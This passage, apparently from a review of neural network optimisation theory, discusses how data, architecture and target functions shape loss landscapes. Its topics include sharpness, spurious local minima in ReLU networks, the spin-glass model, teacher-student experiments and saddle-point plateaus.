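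The evidence from real networks is suggestive, but Rosenfeld and Risteski sorted the images into groups by eye and offer no formal definition of an opposing signal. Yoo and colleagues object that the account does not predict how much sharpening a given data set will produce. What counts as an opposing signal also depends on the architecture. Rosenfeld and Risteski trained a small network to fit a smooth curve through evenly spaced points, with no outliers in the ordinary sense, and saw the same alternation between two neighbouring groups of points. The network's internal features had made those points unusual. In the ResNet-18, the steep directions lay almost entirely in the first convolutional layer, whereas in a vision transformer they lay mostly in the layer that first encodes the image.

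A VGG network trained with a learning rate small enough to stay close to gradient flow responded more and more strongly to sky-like inputs. With a larger learning rate, the response slowly shrank once the swings began. The loss surface is the same in both runs, but at the edge of stability training moves towards the parts of it where the network relies less on the sky.

### Do larger and harder data sets always give sharper solutions?

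In the formula that Singh and colleagues derived, described earlier, sharpness does not depend on the number of examples, and they confirmed this on subsets of 4,000, 7,000 and 10,000 images. The formula also gives sharper solutions for unbalanced classes. They point out that such data are intuitively easier, since in the extreme case every example belongs to one class and there is nothing to tell apart. Both conclusions conflict with what Cohen and colleagues saw in 2021, and Singh and colleagues suggest that the geometry of the landscape or the behaviour of the optimiser may explain the difference.

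The formulas don't conflict, however. Singh and colleagues assume whitened inputs, so σᵢ²/N has the same value a in every direction. For a network with one output, Q is then m/a, where m is the mean squared label, so Q doesn't depend on the number of examples. Substituting this into the upper bound of Yoo and colleagues gives D·a^(1/D)·m^(1 − 1/D), which is the formula of Singh and colleagues for one output. Whitening removes the weak directions that make Q large, and so removes the effect of data set size.

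The two groups also worked on opposite sides of a threshold. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. Yoo and colleagues used at most 1,000 images, so each new image could add a direction the earlier ones didn't cover. Singh and colleagues require at least as many examples as input values. In that range a linear model generally can't fit every label, so the argument that Q can only rise no longer holds, and Q may level off or even fall. Neither theory gives the threshold for a nonlinear network, which learns its own features and can fit far more than 3,072 labels.

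The two sides mean different things by "easy" data. Cohen and colleagues meant data that a network fits without much sharpening, and Q is one way to make that precise. Singh and colleagues varied the balance between classes, and the effect they found depends on the label encoding. Their labels have one column per class, so a bigger class makes its column stronger. Yoo and colleagues use a single output with targets of 1 and −1, so the mean squared label is 1 whatever the balance. With whitened inputs and an exact fit, the imbalance would then not affect the sharpness.

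For raw images, the evidence favours Cohen and Yoo, since the prediction about class balance held only for whitened ones. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) offers some further support. It trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, randomising a larger share of the training data each time. Every network reached 100% training accuracy, and those trained on more randomised data were sharper on two measures that allow for the scale of the weights. But all the measurements used the original images, so the networks trained on randomised data were not at a minimum of the loss used to compare them. A more direct test would train the same network on raw and whitened versions of the same images, with sample sizes above and below 3,072.

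## Which data sets and architectures produce bad local minima?

Training can fail even where the surface is gentle, by stopping at a bad local minimum. Three data points are enough to show how. Take a ReLU network with one input and two hidden units,

f(x) = v₁·ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + v₂·ReLU(w₂x + b₂) + c

and train it on (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose both hidden units compute ReLU(x + 2), with v₁ = 1, v₂ = −1 and c = 2/3. Since x + 2 is positive for all three inputs, both units are active on every example and ReLU changes nothing, so the network acts as a straight line. The two units cancel, which leaves the constant 2/3. No straight line fits these points better, and its mean squared error is 2/9.

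A small enough change to the seven parameters leaves both units active on all three examples. The network's outputs on them still lie on a straight line, so its error can't fall below 2/9, and these parameters are a local minimum. The minimum is spurious because two ReLU units can fit all three examples exactly, with ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|.

If the labels are instead 0, 1 and 2, the points lie on the line x + 1, and the region where both units are active contains a perfect fit, for example ReLU(x + 2) − 1. The network and the inputs are the same, so the labels alone determine whether this region contains a bad local minimum.

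### Where bad minima cannot occur

Linear networks don't have this trap, because they can compute only straight lines and the best line is their global minimum. Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that every local minimum of a two-layer linear network with squared error is global, and Kawaguchi's theorem, described earlier, extended this to any depth. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) proves the same for every convex differentiable loss, including cross-entropy, provided that the hidden layers are at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers. Even linear networks can have bad local minima with some convex losses that have sharp corners.

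Gori and Tesi proved in 1992 that, under certain conditions on the network, gradient descent does not get stuck if the classes are linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary (a line, for inputs in a plane) can divide them.

ReLU networks can have bad local minima even on separable data, because a ReLU unit can switch off completely. If every unit in some layer outputs zero on every example, the network's output is constant, and once the last bias equals the mean label, no small change lowers the loss. Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016) proved in *Local Minima in Training of Neural Networks* that such a point is never a global minimum if the first layer has at least three units and the average label at some input differs from the overall average. Almost any regression data set meets the condition on labels. Even when the labels 0, 1 and 2 lie on a line, the small network can get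 stuck with both units off, where it outputs 1 everywhere and has a mean squared error of 2/3, although a perfect fit exists.

### Why almost every other data set has them

Traps like the three-point one are close to universal. *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima* (Christof and Kowalczyk, 2022) proves that if no linear function fits the labels exactly, a fully connected network has spurious local minima at which it computes the best linear fit. The proof covers networks of any depth with one output and at least two units in each hidden layer. Each activation function must have a sloping straight segment but not be a polynomial. ReLU, leaky ReLU (which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero) and several others meet this condition.

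Yun and colleagues had already proved this for networks with one hidden layer and leaky-ReLU-type activations, trained with squared error. The newer theorem also covers general differentiable losses and infinitely many examples. If the activation function has a horizontal segment, as ReLU does, spurious minima also exist whenever the labels are not all the same.

These minima form large connected sets. In a network with m parameters and d inputs, the minima that compute the best line form a set of dimension at least m − d − 1, which is 5 of the 7 dimensions in the small network. The minima with a layer switched off form a set of dimension at least m − 1, or 6 of the 7.

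The points are local minima because a network whose units all stay on their straight segments is linear, so it cannot beat the best line. It is harder to show that a better point always exists. With one hidden layer, one unit can produce the best line while a second adds its own output multiplied by a small positive number s. The mean squared error then changes by about 2s times the average of (error × second unit's output). In the three-point example, the errors (output minus label) are −1/3, 2/3 and −1/3, and a unit computing ReLU(x) outputs 0, 0 and 1. The average product is −1/9, so adding a small multiple of this unit's output lowers the loss.

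Suppose that no unit could help in this way. Then the errors would have an average product of zero with every function that a single unit can compute. But by the universal approximation theorem, sums of such functions can approximate any continuous function, including the errors themselves. The errors would therefore be zero, so the labels would lie on a line after all.

The flexibility that makes nonlinear networks useful thus guarantees that the linear solution is not the best one. Christof and Kowalczyk note that the idea extends to networks with shortcut connections. They also cite results for squared error showing that the loss at these minima can be arbitrarily far above the best loss, and that penalizing large weights does not in general remove them. The exceptions are limited to data that a linear function fits exactly and data sets with a single example.

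### Data sets built to trap small networks

Bad minima can also occur when a network doesn't act as one straight line. Świrszcz and colleagues looked for the smallest data sets that produce bad local minima, and one of theirs has the five points (5, 2), (4, 1), (3, 0), (1, −3) and (−1, 3). A network with a single ReLU unit can compute ReLU(x − 3), which fits the three points on the right exactly and outputs zero for the other two, giving a total squared error of 18. Using the unit to fit the leftmost point instead would lower the error to 14, but the unit would have to switch from being active on the right to being active on the left, and no small step in that direction reduces the error.

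With three units, a bad local minimum can arise from how the units are divided between groups of inputs. Another of their data sets has three points near x = 0 and three near x = 11. The total squared error is 1/6 if two units serve the left-hand group and one serves the right, and 2/3 if one serves the left and two serve the right. Both arrangements are local minima, and in the worse one no gradient moves a unit from the right-hand group to the left.

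Bad local minima were much harder to construct for sigmoid units. A sigmoid is a smooth S-shaped activation function with no straight segment, so the theorem of Christof and Kowalczyk does not cover it. Świrszcz and colleagues fixed the weights of a network with two hidden units and ran gradient descent on the data points, moving them until the gradient with respect to the weights vanished. Starting from random data, this almost always produced a saddle. They had to place the points carefully to get a minimum, and the smallest data set they found that produces a bad one has ten points arranged roughly in a figure of eight. At that minimum the loss is 0.578 and the network classifies four of the ten points correctly, while elsewhere on the same surface the loss is 0.382 and it classifies eight correctly.

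All nine eigenvalues of the Hessian at this bad local minimum are positive, from 0.0008 to 6.4. The minimum is therefore isolated, with higher loss at every nearby point, whereas the three-point network has flat families of minima.

### Minima with a way out

A path along which the loss never rises leads from the three-point minimum to zero loss. First, v₁ and v₂ shrink to zero together, which leaves the output at 2/3. The hidden units then have no effect on the loss, so the first can change to ReLU(x) and the second to ReLU(−x) without changing it. Finally, v₁ and v₂ rise from 0 to 1 while c falls from 2/3 to 0. A fraction t of the way along this last stretch, the mean squared error is (1 − t)²·2/9, which falls steadily to zero. Full-batch gradient descent would not follow this path, because the gradient is zero at its start.

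*On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) proves that there are no bad local valleys if some hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples and the layers after it get steadily narrower. A bad local valley is a connected region of weight settings, all with loss below some level, within which the loss can't get close to its lowest possible value. The theorem applies to every convex loss and to activation functions like leaky ReLU, and its only requirement on the data is that the inputs are distinct.

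The proof generalises the escape route. Take one hidden layer with at least N units for N examples, and write down each unit's outputs on the examples as a column of N numbers. If there are fewer than N independent columns, some unit's column is a combination of the others. Its outgoing weights can be shared out among those others without changing the network's output, and after that the unit has no influence on the loss. Its bias can then move until its column is no longer a combination of the rest. Repeating this step gives N independent columns. The outgoing weights can now produce any N outputs, and since the loss is convex in those weights, a straight line leads down to the minimum. (In the three-point network there are only two units, but the constant c supplies a third column.)

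A leaky-ReLU network with three hidden units, trained on the same three points, satisfies the conditions of both theorems. Christof and Kowalczyk's theorem implies that it has bad local minima, and Nguyen's implies that it has no bad valleys. Both can be true because the bad minima are flat, and a path along the flat part leads to a place where the loss starts to fall. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* states that its theorem does not rule out such minima. It also describes the reverse case, where the surface has no bad local minima but the loss keeps decreasing forever towards a value that is too high.

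With a first layer of at least 2N units, there is only one valley. Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, reduced this to N + 1 and showed that N is not always enough in a two-layer network. (Whether separate solutions are connected in practice comes later.)

These widths are much larger than those used in practice. For the 60,000 digits of MNIST, Nguyen's theorem requires a layer of 60,000 units, and if that is the first layer, its weights alone number 47 million. A separate result drops the width requirement if the hidden layers narrow towards the output and the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that no input is a weighted sum of the others. A thousand CIFAR-10 photographs could be linearly independent because each has 3,072 values, but the full MNIST set can't be, because each digit has only 784.

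Even a loss surface without bad valleys can be very hard to train on. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied tree tensor networks, which generalise linear networks by multiplying signals where the branches of a tree meet. They proved that, for every target such a network can represent, a path along which the loss never rises leads from any non-optimal point to a point with lower loss. Yet these networks can represent parity functions, whose output depends on whether the number of ones among some chosen bits is odd or even, and gradient descent provably can't learn those in a reasonable number of steps. Furman and colleagues suggest that very flat saddles cause the difficulty.

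### Does training end up in them?

Whether training ends in a bad local minimum depends on where it starts, and a wider network is less likely to start badly. Suppose that in the three-point problem each w starts at 1 or −1 and each b starts uniformly at random between −2 and 2. A unit's kink, the input at which it switches on or off, then falls outside the range of the data half the time, and the unit acts as a straight line on all the examples. The whole network starts as a straight line on the examples with probability 1/4 if it has two hidden units, and about one in a thousand if it has ten. Training can still move kinks into or out of the range of the data, so a network that starts as a straight line may still reach a good minimum.

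Świrszcz and colleagues measured how often a network with one hidden layer solved two tiny classification problems from random starts. In XOR, the points are the corners of a square, and diagonally opposite corners belong to the same class. In their "flattened" version, two of the corners move towards the middle. The table gives the share of starts that succeeded.

| Activation and optimiser | XOR, 2 units | XOR, 7 units | Flattened, 2 units | Flattened, 7 units |
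|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, gradient descent | 23% | 89% | 16% | 86% |
| ReLU, Adam | 28% | 97% | 7% | 69% |
| Sigmoid, gradient descent | 90% | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| Sigmoid, Adam | 79% | 100% | 0% | 58% |

Wider networks do better in every row, and moving two points makes the results worse in nearly all of them. The optimiser also matters a great deal. With seven sigmoid units, Adam solved the flattened problem from 58% of starts, while plain gradient descent solved it from 100% on the same loss surface. Świrszcz and colleagues did not check that the failed runs had reached local minima, and some may just have been slow. But the failed ReLU networks were almost linear near the data points, much like the network in the three-point trap. Gradient descent on random batches could solve the flattened problem with two units, where full-batch methods often failed. One likely reason is that the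 average gradient can be zero while the gradients of single examples are not, so random batches keep the weights moving.

When one network learns to copy another, gradient flow can reach bad local minima. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) reports that a few extra units largely suppress them, but *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) constructs a bad minimum that persists at every width.

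### The spin-glass model

The best-known theoretical case for the benefits of size comes from the spin-glass model. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) wrote the output of a ReLU network as a sum over paths, each running from one input through one unit in each layer to the output. If all the units on a path are on, the path contributes its input multiplied by the weights along the way. Otherwise it contributes nothing.

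They then put chance in place of the data. In the model each path has its own random input, drawn independently from a bell curve, whereas in a real network one input value feeds every path that starts from it. Each path is on with the same probability, whatever the input. Further assumptions allow many weights to be copies of a smaller set, spread evenly through the network, and fix the weights' total squared size. Up to constants, the loss is then

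Σ X(i₁, …, i_H) · w(i₁) · w(i₂) ⋯ w(i_H)

where H is the number of layers of weights and every X is an independent random number. Physicists had already worked out the critical points of this expression, which is the energy of a spin glass.

For very large systems, all the critical points with only a few downhill directions lie in a band of low loss just above the global minimum. Any critical point above the band is almost certainly a saddle with many downhill directions. Gradient descent should therefore end in the band, where the minima are about equally good. Reaching the global minimum would take exponentially long, but Choromanska and colleagues consider this harmless because the global minimum often overfits.

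"The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks" tests its spin-glass model by training 1,000 networks at each of five widths, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on MNIST digits shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. The rescaled test loss varied less from run to run as the networks got wider, and the narrow ones sometimes reached poor solutions. The correlation between training loss and test loss also fell, from 0.76 at 25 units to 0.41 at 500, so in the wide networks a lower training loss was a weaker predictor of a lower test loss.

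This is decent evidence about width on one easy data set. The spin-glass model can't show which data sets produce bad minima, because it contains no data. *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) extends the model beyond ReLU but calls its assumptions about the network and the data "very strong". Huang and Deng add that the assumptions of independence and redundancy remain unverified for practical architectures. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), researchers have more recently stopped trying to derive explicit links to neural networks and instead use spin glasses as a manageable setting for studying gradient descent.

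### What more examples change

Collecting more examples removes some bad minima, but others remain however large the sample. For example, if x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 and y = |x|, the population loss has the same kind of bad minimum as the loss on the three points, because Christof and Kowalczyk's theorem also covers infinite data.

If the true relation is a straight line plus random noise, the sample size affects how bad the local minima are. A few noisy points almost never lie exactly on a line, so the training loss has bad minima where the network computes the best line. In the population, no network can do better than that line, so the same minima are global. On a given sample, a network can achieve a lower loss than the best line only by fitting the noise, and this gap shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows and the network size stays fixed.

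The theorem of Mei and colleagues described earlier matches the critical points of the training loss to those of the population loss. One can therefore study the population loss, which is often simpler, and carry its good properties over to the training loss once the examples sufficiently outnumber the parameters. Mei and colleagues used this method to characterise the whole landscape for a non-convex form of two-class classification, a kind of regression that resists outliers, and a mixture of Gaussian clusters.

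This theorem and Nguyen's apply to networks of very different widths. On MNIST, a network with ten outputs and one hidden layer of 75 units has about 60,000 parameters, so the theorem on matching critical points requires fewer than 75 units. The theorem on the absence of bad valleys requires 60,000 units. Most networks that people train on MNIST have widths between these two, so neither theorem applies to them.

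### Mislabelled and more varied training sets

Researchers can list nearly all the minima of a small enough network. Those who map the energy surfaces of molecules have done this with their field's search methods, which also find the lowest passes between neighbouring minima. Their main test problem was to predict which of four stable shapes a cluster of three atoms would settle into, given two of the three distances between the atoms. The network had ten hidden units and 74 parameters, and it trained on 1,000 examples. A small penalty on large weights removed the flat directions, so that each minimum was a separate point.

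The researchers gave a chosen share of the training examples a wrong label. They also compared starting positions drawn from a small box with more varied ones from a larger box.

| Share mislabelled | Minima, small box | Passes, small box | Minima, large box | Passes, large box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 20 | 122 | 592 |
| 10% | 13 | 66 | 266 | 960 |
| 50% | 26 | 155 | 394 | 1,474 |
| 100% | 20 | 148 | 490 | 1,395 |

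Wrong labels increased the number of minima three- or fourfold, and more varied inputs increased it by a factor of 15 or more. The researchers attribute this to more sets of weights competing to fit the data when the right answer is less certain. The loss at the global minimum also rose. For the large box, it went from 0.85 with correct labels to 1.32 with every label wrong.

Surfaces with more minima did not have much worse ones. The researchers scored each minimum by AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks examples, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. For the large box, the standard deviation of the training AUC across minima was 0.004 with correct labels and 0.006 with every label wrong. All of these surfaces also had the shape of a single funnel, even with completely wrong labels, so the researchers attribute the funnel to the architecture.

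Test scores were less uniform. Across a sample of low-lying minima for MNIST networks with the same number of hidden units, the standard deviation of the test score rose from 0.010 with correct labels to 0.072 when every label was wrong. This departs from the spin-glass picture, in which the minima that training reaches should all perform about equally well.

Depth and sample size had much larger effects on the number of minima. For the large box and 1,000 examples, the network with one hidden layer had 122 minima, one with two hidden layers and 69 parameters had 3,630, and one with three hidden layers and 72 parameters had 13,298. With only 100 examples, the searches found 65,591 minima for two hidden layers and 193,036 for three before stopping, and both lists are far from complete. Removing connections from the single-layer network, so that each hidden unit kept only its two or three nearest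 neighbours in the layers on either side, also increased the number of minima. With one neighbour each, only two minima were left, and both performed poorly, probably because the network had become too small.

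## How does the function being learned change the chance of getting stuck?

When the chemistry researchers gave their small network wrong labels, the loss surface gained minima, but the lowest loss the network could reach also rose. To isolate the target's effect on training, it helps to know in advance that the network can fit the target perfectly.

In a teacher-student experiment, researchers fix the weights of one network, the teacher, feed it random inputs and use its outputs as labels to train a second network, the student. If the student has the same architecture and at least as many units, copying the teacher's weights gives zero loss, so a student that stops above zero is stuck. Changing the teacher's weights changes the labels but not the inputs, the student or the training method.

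### Bad minima with a perfect teacher

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied a network that adds up the outputs of k ReLU units:

f(x) = ReLU(w₁·x) + … + ReLU(w_k·x)

The inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and the teacher's weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The loss is the population loss, so a shortage of examples can't create bad minima. The straight-line trap from the three-point example can't occur either, because the units have no bias and so each one switches on or off at the origin, in the middle of the data. Even so, Safran and Shamir proved that bad local minima exist when teacher and student both have k units, for every k from 6 to 20.

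Their proof starts from a computer search. They ran gradient descent until the gradient was almost zero, at a point where the loss curved upward in every direction. Let ε be the size of the remaining gradient, λ the smallest curvature and B a limit on how fast the curvature changes. At distance t from the point, in any direction, the loss has risen by at least

−ε·t + λ·t²/2 − B·t³/6

If ε is small enough, this is positive at some small distance r. The loss everywhere on the sphere of radius r is then higher than at its centre, so the sphere must enclose a local minimum. The loss at the centre is too high for that minimum to have zero loss. A second argument extends the result to nearly all teachers with random Gaussian weights when there are many input features, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular.

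Training also reaches these minima more often as the number of units grows. In 1,000 runs for each size, 0.3% ended at a bad minimum with six teacher units, 34.6% with ten, and 94% with 20. But the stuck students had learned most of the function. Their average loss was 0.025 with six teacher units and 0.033 with 20, or about 2% and 1% of the loss of a student that always gave the average label (about 1.02 and 3.41).

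### Units that point the wrong way

In the bad minimum that Safran and Shamir found with six units, five student units each nearly match a different teacher unit. The sixth should match the remaining teacher unit but points away from it, with a weight of −0.60 along that unit's direction. The other five each have a weight of 0.31 along the same direction, and the six weights add up to 0.94, close to the teacher's 1.

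A student unit can get stuck with weights −v where the teacher has v because ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z|. The unit's |z| half is right and its z half has the wrong sign, so its error is exactly the linear function v·x. The other units can supply most of that function by leaning towards v, which makes them only slightly less accurate. This leaves little error to drive the reversed unit towards v. Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues found in *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) that many common activation functions also split into a linear and a symmetric part.

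*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) turns this pattern into a theory that predicts the loss at each kind of minimum. With Gaussian inputs, the average product of the outputs of two ReLU units with weights w and v is

‖w‖·‖v‖·(sin θ + (π − θ)·cos θ) / 2π

where θ is the angle between them. Multiplying out the squared error gives a sum of such products. The loss therefore depends only on the overlaps (dot products) of the student's weight vectors with one another and with the teacher's. For 17 units on each side and 784 inputs, 442 overlaps replace 13,328 weights.

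At these minima, the student's units fall into two groups, one reversed and one aligned, and the units within each group have matching overlaps. For each number of reversed units, this leaves 11 equations in 11 unknowns, whose solution gives the loss. When gradient flow was run from 10,000 random starts, the final losses clustered at the predicted levels instead of spreading over a continuous range. As the number of reversed units grows, the aligned units have to compensate more, until the arrangement is no longer stable.

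The pattern held under several changes to the setup. With 784, 392 or 196 inputs and random teachers that were only roughly perpendicular, the loss levels blurred but stayed in place. Reversed units also appeared with leaky ReLU. They did not appear with erf, a smooth S-shaped function, although that test used only a few starts. This fits the explanation above, because reversing an erf unit flips the sign of its whole output, so no part of it is correct.

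Shortcut connections offer another check, because a connection from the input straight to the output can supply the missing linear function. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* proves that, with these connections, every local minimum with non-negative output weights is an exact fit if the teacher's weight vectors all lie in one plane.

### One or two extra units

The researchers behind the overlap theory also gave the student one or two more units than its 17-unit teacher. These are the shares of the 10,000 runs that ended at each kind of minimum:

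| Reversed units | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero loss) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

One extra unit removed the lowest bad loss level, the one with a single reversed unit, but levels with two or more reversed units remained. The table omits nearly a fifth of the runs with 18 units. Some of these probably ended with five or six reversed units, since such minima exist at that width.

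Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, explain why an extra unit helps. Suppose a unit with weights w at a bad minimum is split into two, with weights αw and (1 − α)w for some α between 0 and 1. The network computes the same function, and the gradient is still zero. If the two parts then move slightly in opposite directions, their effects on the output cancel to first order, so the Gauss-Newton term contributes no curvature. The remaining curvature comes from the residual term, which can be negative, making the minimum a saddle.

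They proved that splitting at least one of the units does this, provided that the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to no more than the number of teacher units. All the minima they found with 6 to 100 units met this condition, and in each of them splitting any unit would have worked. But the theorem covers only minima carried over from the narrower network. The minima that survive with 18 student units are new arrangements that do not come from splitting a unit or adding an idle one.

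The benefit of the second extra unit is less certain than it appears in the table. In a separate comparison of training methods in the same 2026 work, plain gradient descent reached zero loss in only 77.50% of runs with 19 units. Safran and Shamir, who started from smaller random weights, found no bad minima in 1,000 runs with two extra units, for any teacher they tried.

Training the output weights as well, instead of fixing them at 1, made no difference with 17 units, where 13.24% of students reached zero loss. With 19 units, 99.48% did. Another method kept the student's weight vectors perpendicular, which prevents the aligned units from compensating. The separate loss levels disappeared, but students with 17 units never came close to matching the teacher.

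### Easy and hard teachers

The teachers so far all had perpendicular or nearly perpendicular weight vectors and equal positive output weights. Martinelli and colleagues built 150 teachers whose units cut the input space into stripes and checkerboards like those of the XOR problem. They expected random teachers to be easy to learn because their weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, but Safran and Shamir's results show that only small ones are easy.

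Students of the same width as these checkerboard teachers often got stuck. For one teacher with four units and four inputs, none of the 20 students reached zero loss. Wider students did better, but the extra width helped less as the number of teacher units per input grew. Learning some of the hardest teachers required students eight times as wide and much longer training.

Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, compared three kinds of teacher directly:

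- Maximally dissimilar teachers have weight vectors spread as far apart as possible. Half of the output weights are 1 and half are −1.
- Standard teachers have random Gaussian weight vectors, no hidden biases and output weights of random sign.
- Minimally dissimilar teachers have weight vectors within 22.5 degrees of a common direction. All output weights are 1, and different biases separate the units.

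Each student had as many units as its teacher, had trainable biases and output weights, and trained on 10,000 Gaussian inputs. The table shows the share of completed runs that reached zero loss, from up to 1,500 runs per entry.

| Activation | Units | Inputs | Maximally dissimilar | Standard | Minimally dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 2 | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| ReLU | 4 | 2 | 65% | 48% | 31% |
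| ReLU | 8 | 2 | 50% | 27% | 8% |
| ReLU | 4 | 8 | 82% | 79% | 63% |
| softplus (a smooth ReLU) | 4 | 2 | 80% | 30% | 9% |
| softplus | 4 | 8 | 91% | 77% | 34% |
| tanh | 4 | 2 | 82% | 67% | 38% |
| tanh | 4 | 8 | 98% | 98% | 94% |

The networks in each row are the same size and receive the same kind of input, so the gaps between columns come from the target function. With eight ReLU units and two inputs, changing the target function changed the success rate about sixfold. The size of the gap also depends on the activation function, nearly disappearing for tanh with eight inputs but staying large for softplus.

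Adding teacher units made the task harder for every kind of teacher, and going from two inputs to eight made it easier. The trend with inputs may not continue. With 16 inputs and ReLU, the rates fell to 73%, 63% and 48%, but a third of those runs did not finish in the time allowed. With 16 units and two inputs, most ReLU runs did not finish, and standard teachers did best, at 10%.

Teachers with dissimilar units have an advantage partly because of the student's initial weights. Randomly initialised student units point in all directions, so if the teacher's units do too, each is more likely to have a student unit near it. Sandbrink and colleagues calculated this effect for two units in a plane. If θ is the angle between the teacher's weight vectors, the expected overlap between teacher and student under the best pairing is proportional to sin(θ/2), which is zero when the teacher units are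 identical and largest when they point in opposite directions.

### Two ways of getting stuck

Training can move a ReLU unit's kink (its switching point) out of the range of the data, as in the three-point example. The unit is then either always off, or always on and acting as a straight line. Sandbrink and colleagues call minima with such units out-of-bounds minima. A unit that is always off gets no gradient and stays off. One that is always on still gets a gradient, but whether this brings the kink back into range depends on the sign of the unit's output weight. At an interior minimum, every unit has data on both sides of its kink, but the units are in the wrong arrangement. Two student units may have matched the same teacher unit, leaving another teacher unit unmatched.

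Students of maximally dissimilar teachers had fewer units out of bounds than the others, and more of them ended at interior minima. To find out whether the directions or the signs caused this, Sandbrink and colleagues swapped the signs. Teachers with spread-out directions and equal signs often drove units out of bounds, while teachers with similar directions and mixed signs produced more interior minima. Both kinds were only slightly easier to learn than the minimally dissimilar teachers, so a high success rate requires both varied directions and varied signs.

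Teachers whose weight vectors were exactly parallel were easier to match than teachers whose weight vectors were nearly parallel. This is probably because several different student arrangements can compute the same function when the teacher's vectors are exactly parallel.

### Why the two-unit theory gives the opposite ranking

Sandbrink and colleagues also analysed two-unit networks exactly, assuming infinite Gaussian data, no biases and output weights that are always optimal for the current hidden weights. With two inputs, the loss then depends only on the directions of the two student units, so one can plot it in full. When the teacher's two output weights had the same sign, none of the tested runs got stuck, whatever the angle between the teacher units. When the signs were opposite, there were bad minima where both student units matched the same teacher unit. The theory therefore suggests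 that teachers with equal signs, such as the minimally dissimilar ones, should be easier to learn, but the minimally dissimilar teachers were the hardest to learn in the larger experiments.

The theory leaves out the most common way for a student to get stuck when learning from those teachers. It assumes infinite Gaussian data, which have no edge, so a unit's kink always has data on both sides. In the analysis of a single unit, a student that started in a very different direction from the teacher moved its kink far out before coming back. In a sample of 10,000 Gaussian values, the largest is usually just under 4, so a kink that moves beyond that has no data on its far side and may never return.

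In the theory, the output weights also take the correct signs immediately, whereas in ordinary training their signs start at random. In the experiments with one unit, no student that started with the wrong sign matched its teacher. A four-unit student has a 6 in 16 chance of starting with two output weights of each sign, but only a 1 in 16 chance of starting with all four positive, as a minimally dissimilar teacher requires. With two inputs, 31% of students matched such teachers, so some signs must change during training, but a unit with the wrong sign can leave the data before that happens.

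When Sandbrink and colleagues trained two-unit students on finite data, the students did slightly worse with equal signs than with opposite signs, as this explanation predicts. The effect of the angle is less clear. For opposite signs, they report in the main text that more students get stuck as the angle between the teacher units grows, but in an appendix that the success rate rises.

Changing the learning rates tests this more directly. Raising the rate for the output weights and lowering it for the hidden biases gives the output weights time to change sign before units move outside the range of the data. This made training succeed more often for all three kinds of teacher, mainly by keeping more units within that range. Raising the rate for the biases instead made success less likely, and switching to Adam did not help.

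The absence of bad minima for equal signs is also limited to very small networks. Safran and Shamir used teachers with equal signs too, and they found no bad minima when searching networks with fewer than six units but many in larger ones, even with infinite data.

### Real images and real labels

Gaussian inputs vary equally in all directions, so the loss depends only on overlaps. Photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, which can slow training even where no bad minimum exists, as the next section explains. The student networks in these success-rate tables are also small, with one hidden layer and at most 20 units.

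The targets are also special because a small network can compute them exactly. Nobody knows the smallest network that would fit the labels of a real data set, so a network that stops at a positive loss may be stuck or may have reached the lowest loss it can achieve. Christof and Kowalczyk's theorem covers targets for which the smallest network is unknown. It shows that bad minima exist, but not how often training reaches them.

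Martinelli and colleagues came closer to real data by using teachers trained to classify MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. Each teacher had one hidden layer of 64 to 256 units. The researchers then trained students four times as wide on the teachers' outputs for the same images. By grouping the units that recurred across several students, they recovered each teacher's weights closely, and in 14 of 15 cases the recovered network had at most 28% more units than the teacher. Although CIFAR-10 is much harder to classify than MNIST, the teachers trained on it were about as easy to copy, because the students had to learn only the function the teacher computed.

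## Why does training stall on a plateau for some data and not for others?

Many training runs stall because they pass close to a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions, but so gently that thousands of steps make little difference. A student network can also stall at a bad local minimum, where no nearby point has a lower loss. Until the loss drops again, the loss curve doesn't show which of the two has happened.

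The delay depends on the curvature at the saddle. In a direction with curvature −λ, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the saddle by 1 + ηλ at each step. If η = 0.1 and the weights start 0.001 from the saddle, they take about 73 steps to reach a distance of 1 when λ = 1, and about 6,900 steps when λ = 0.01.

### Saddles as the main obstacle

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that saddles slow training more than bad local minima do. They started from results in physics about random functions of many variables. If each of 100 directions were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, only about one critical point in 10³⁰ would be a minimum. In these random functions, as in the spin-glass model, critical points with high error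 are almost always saddles.

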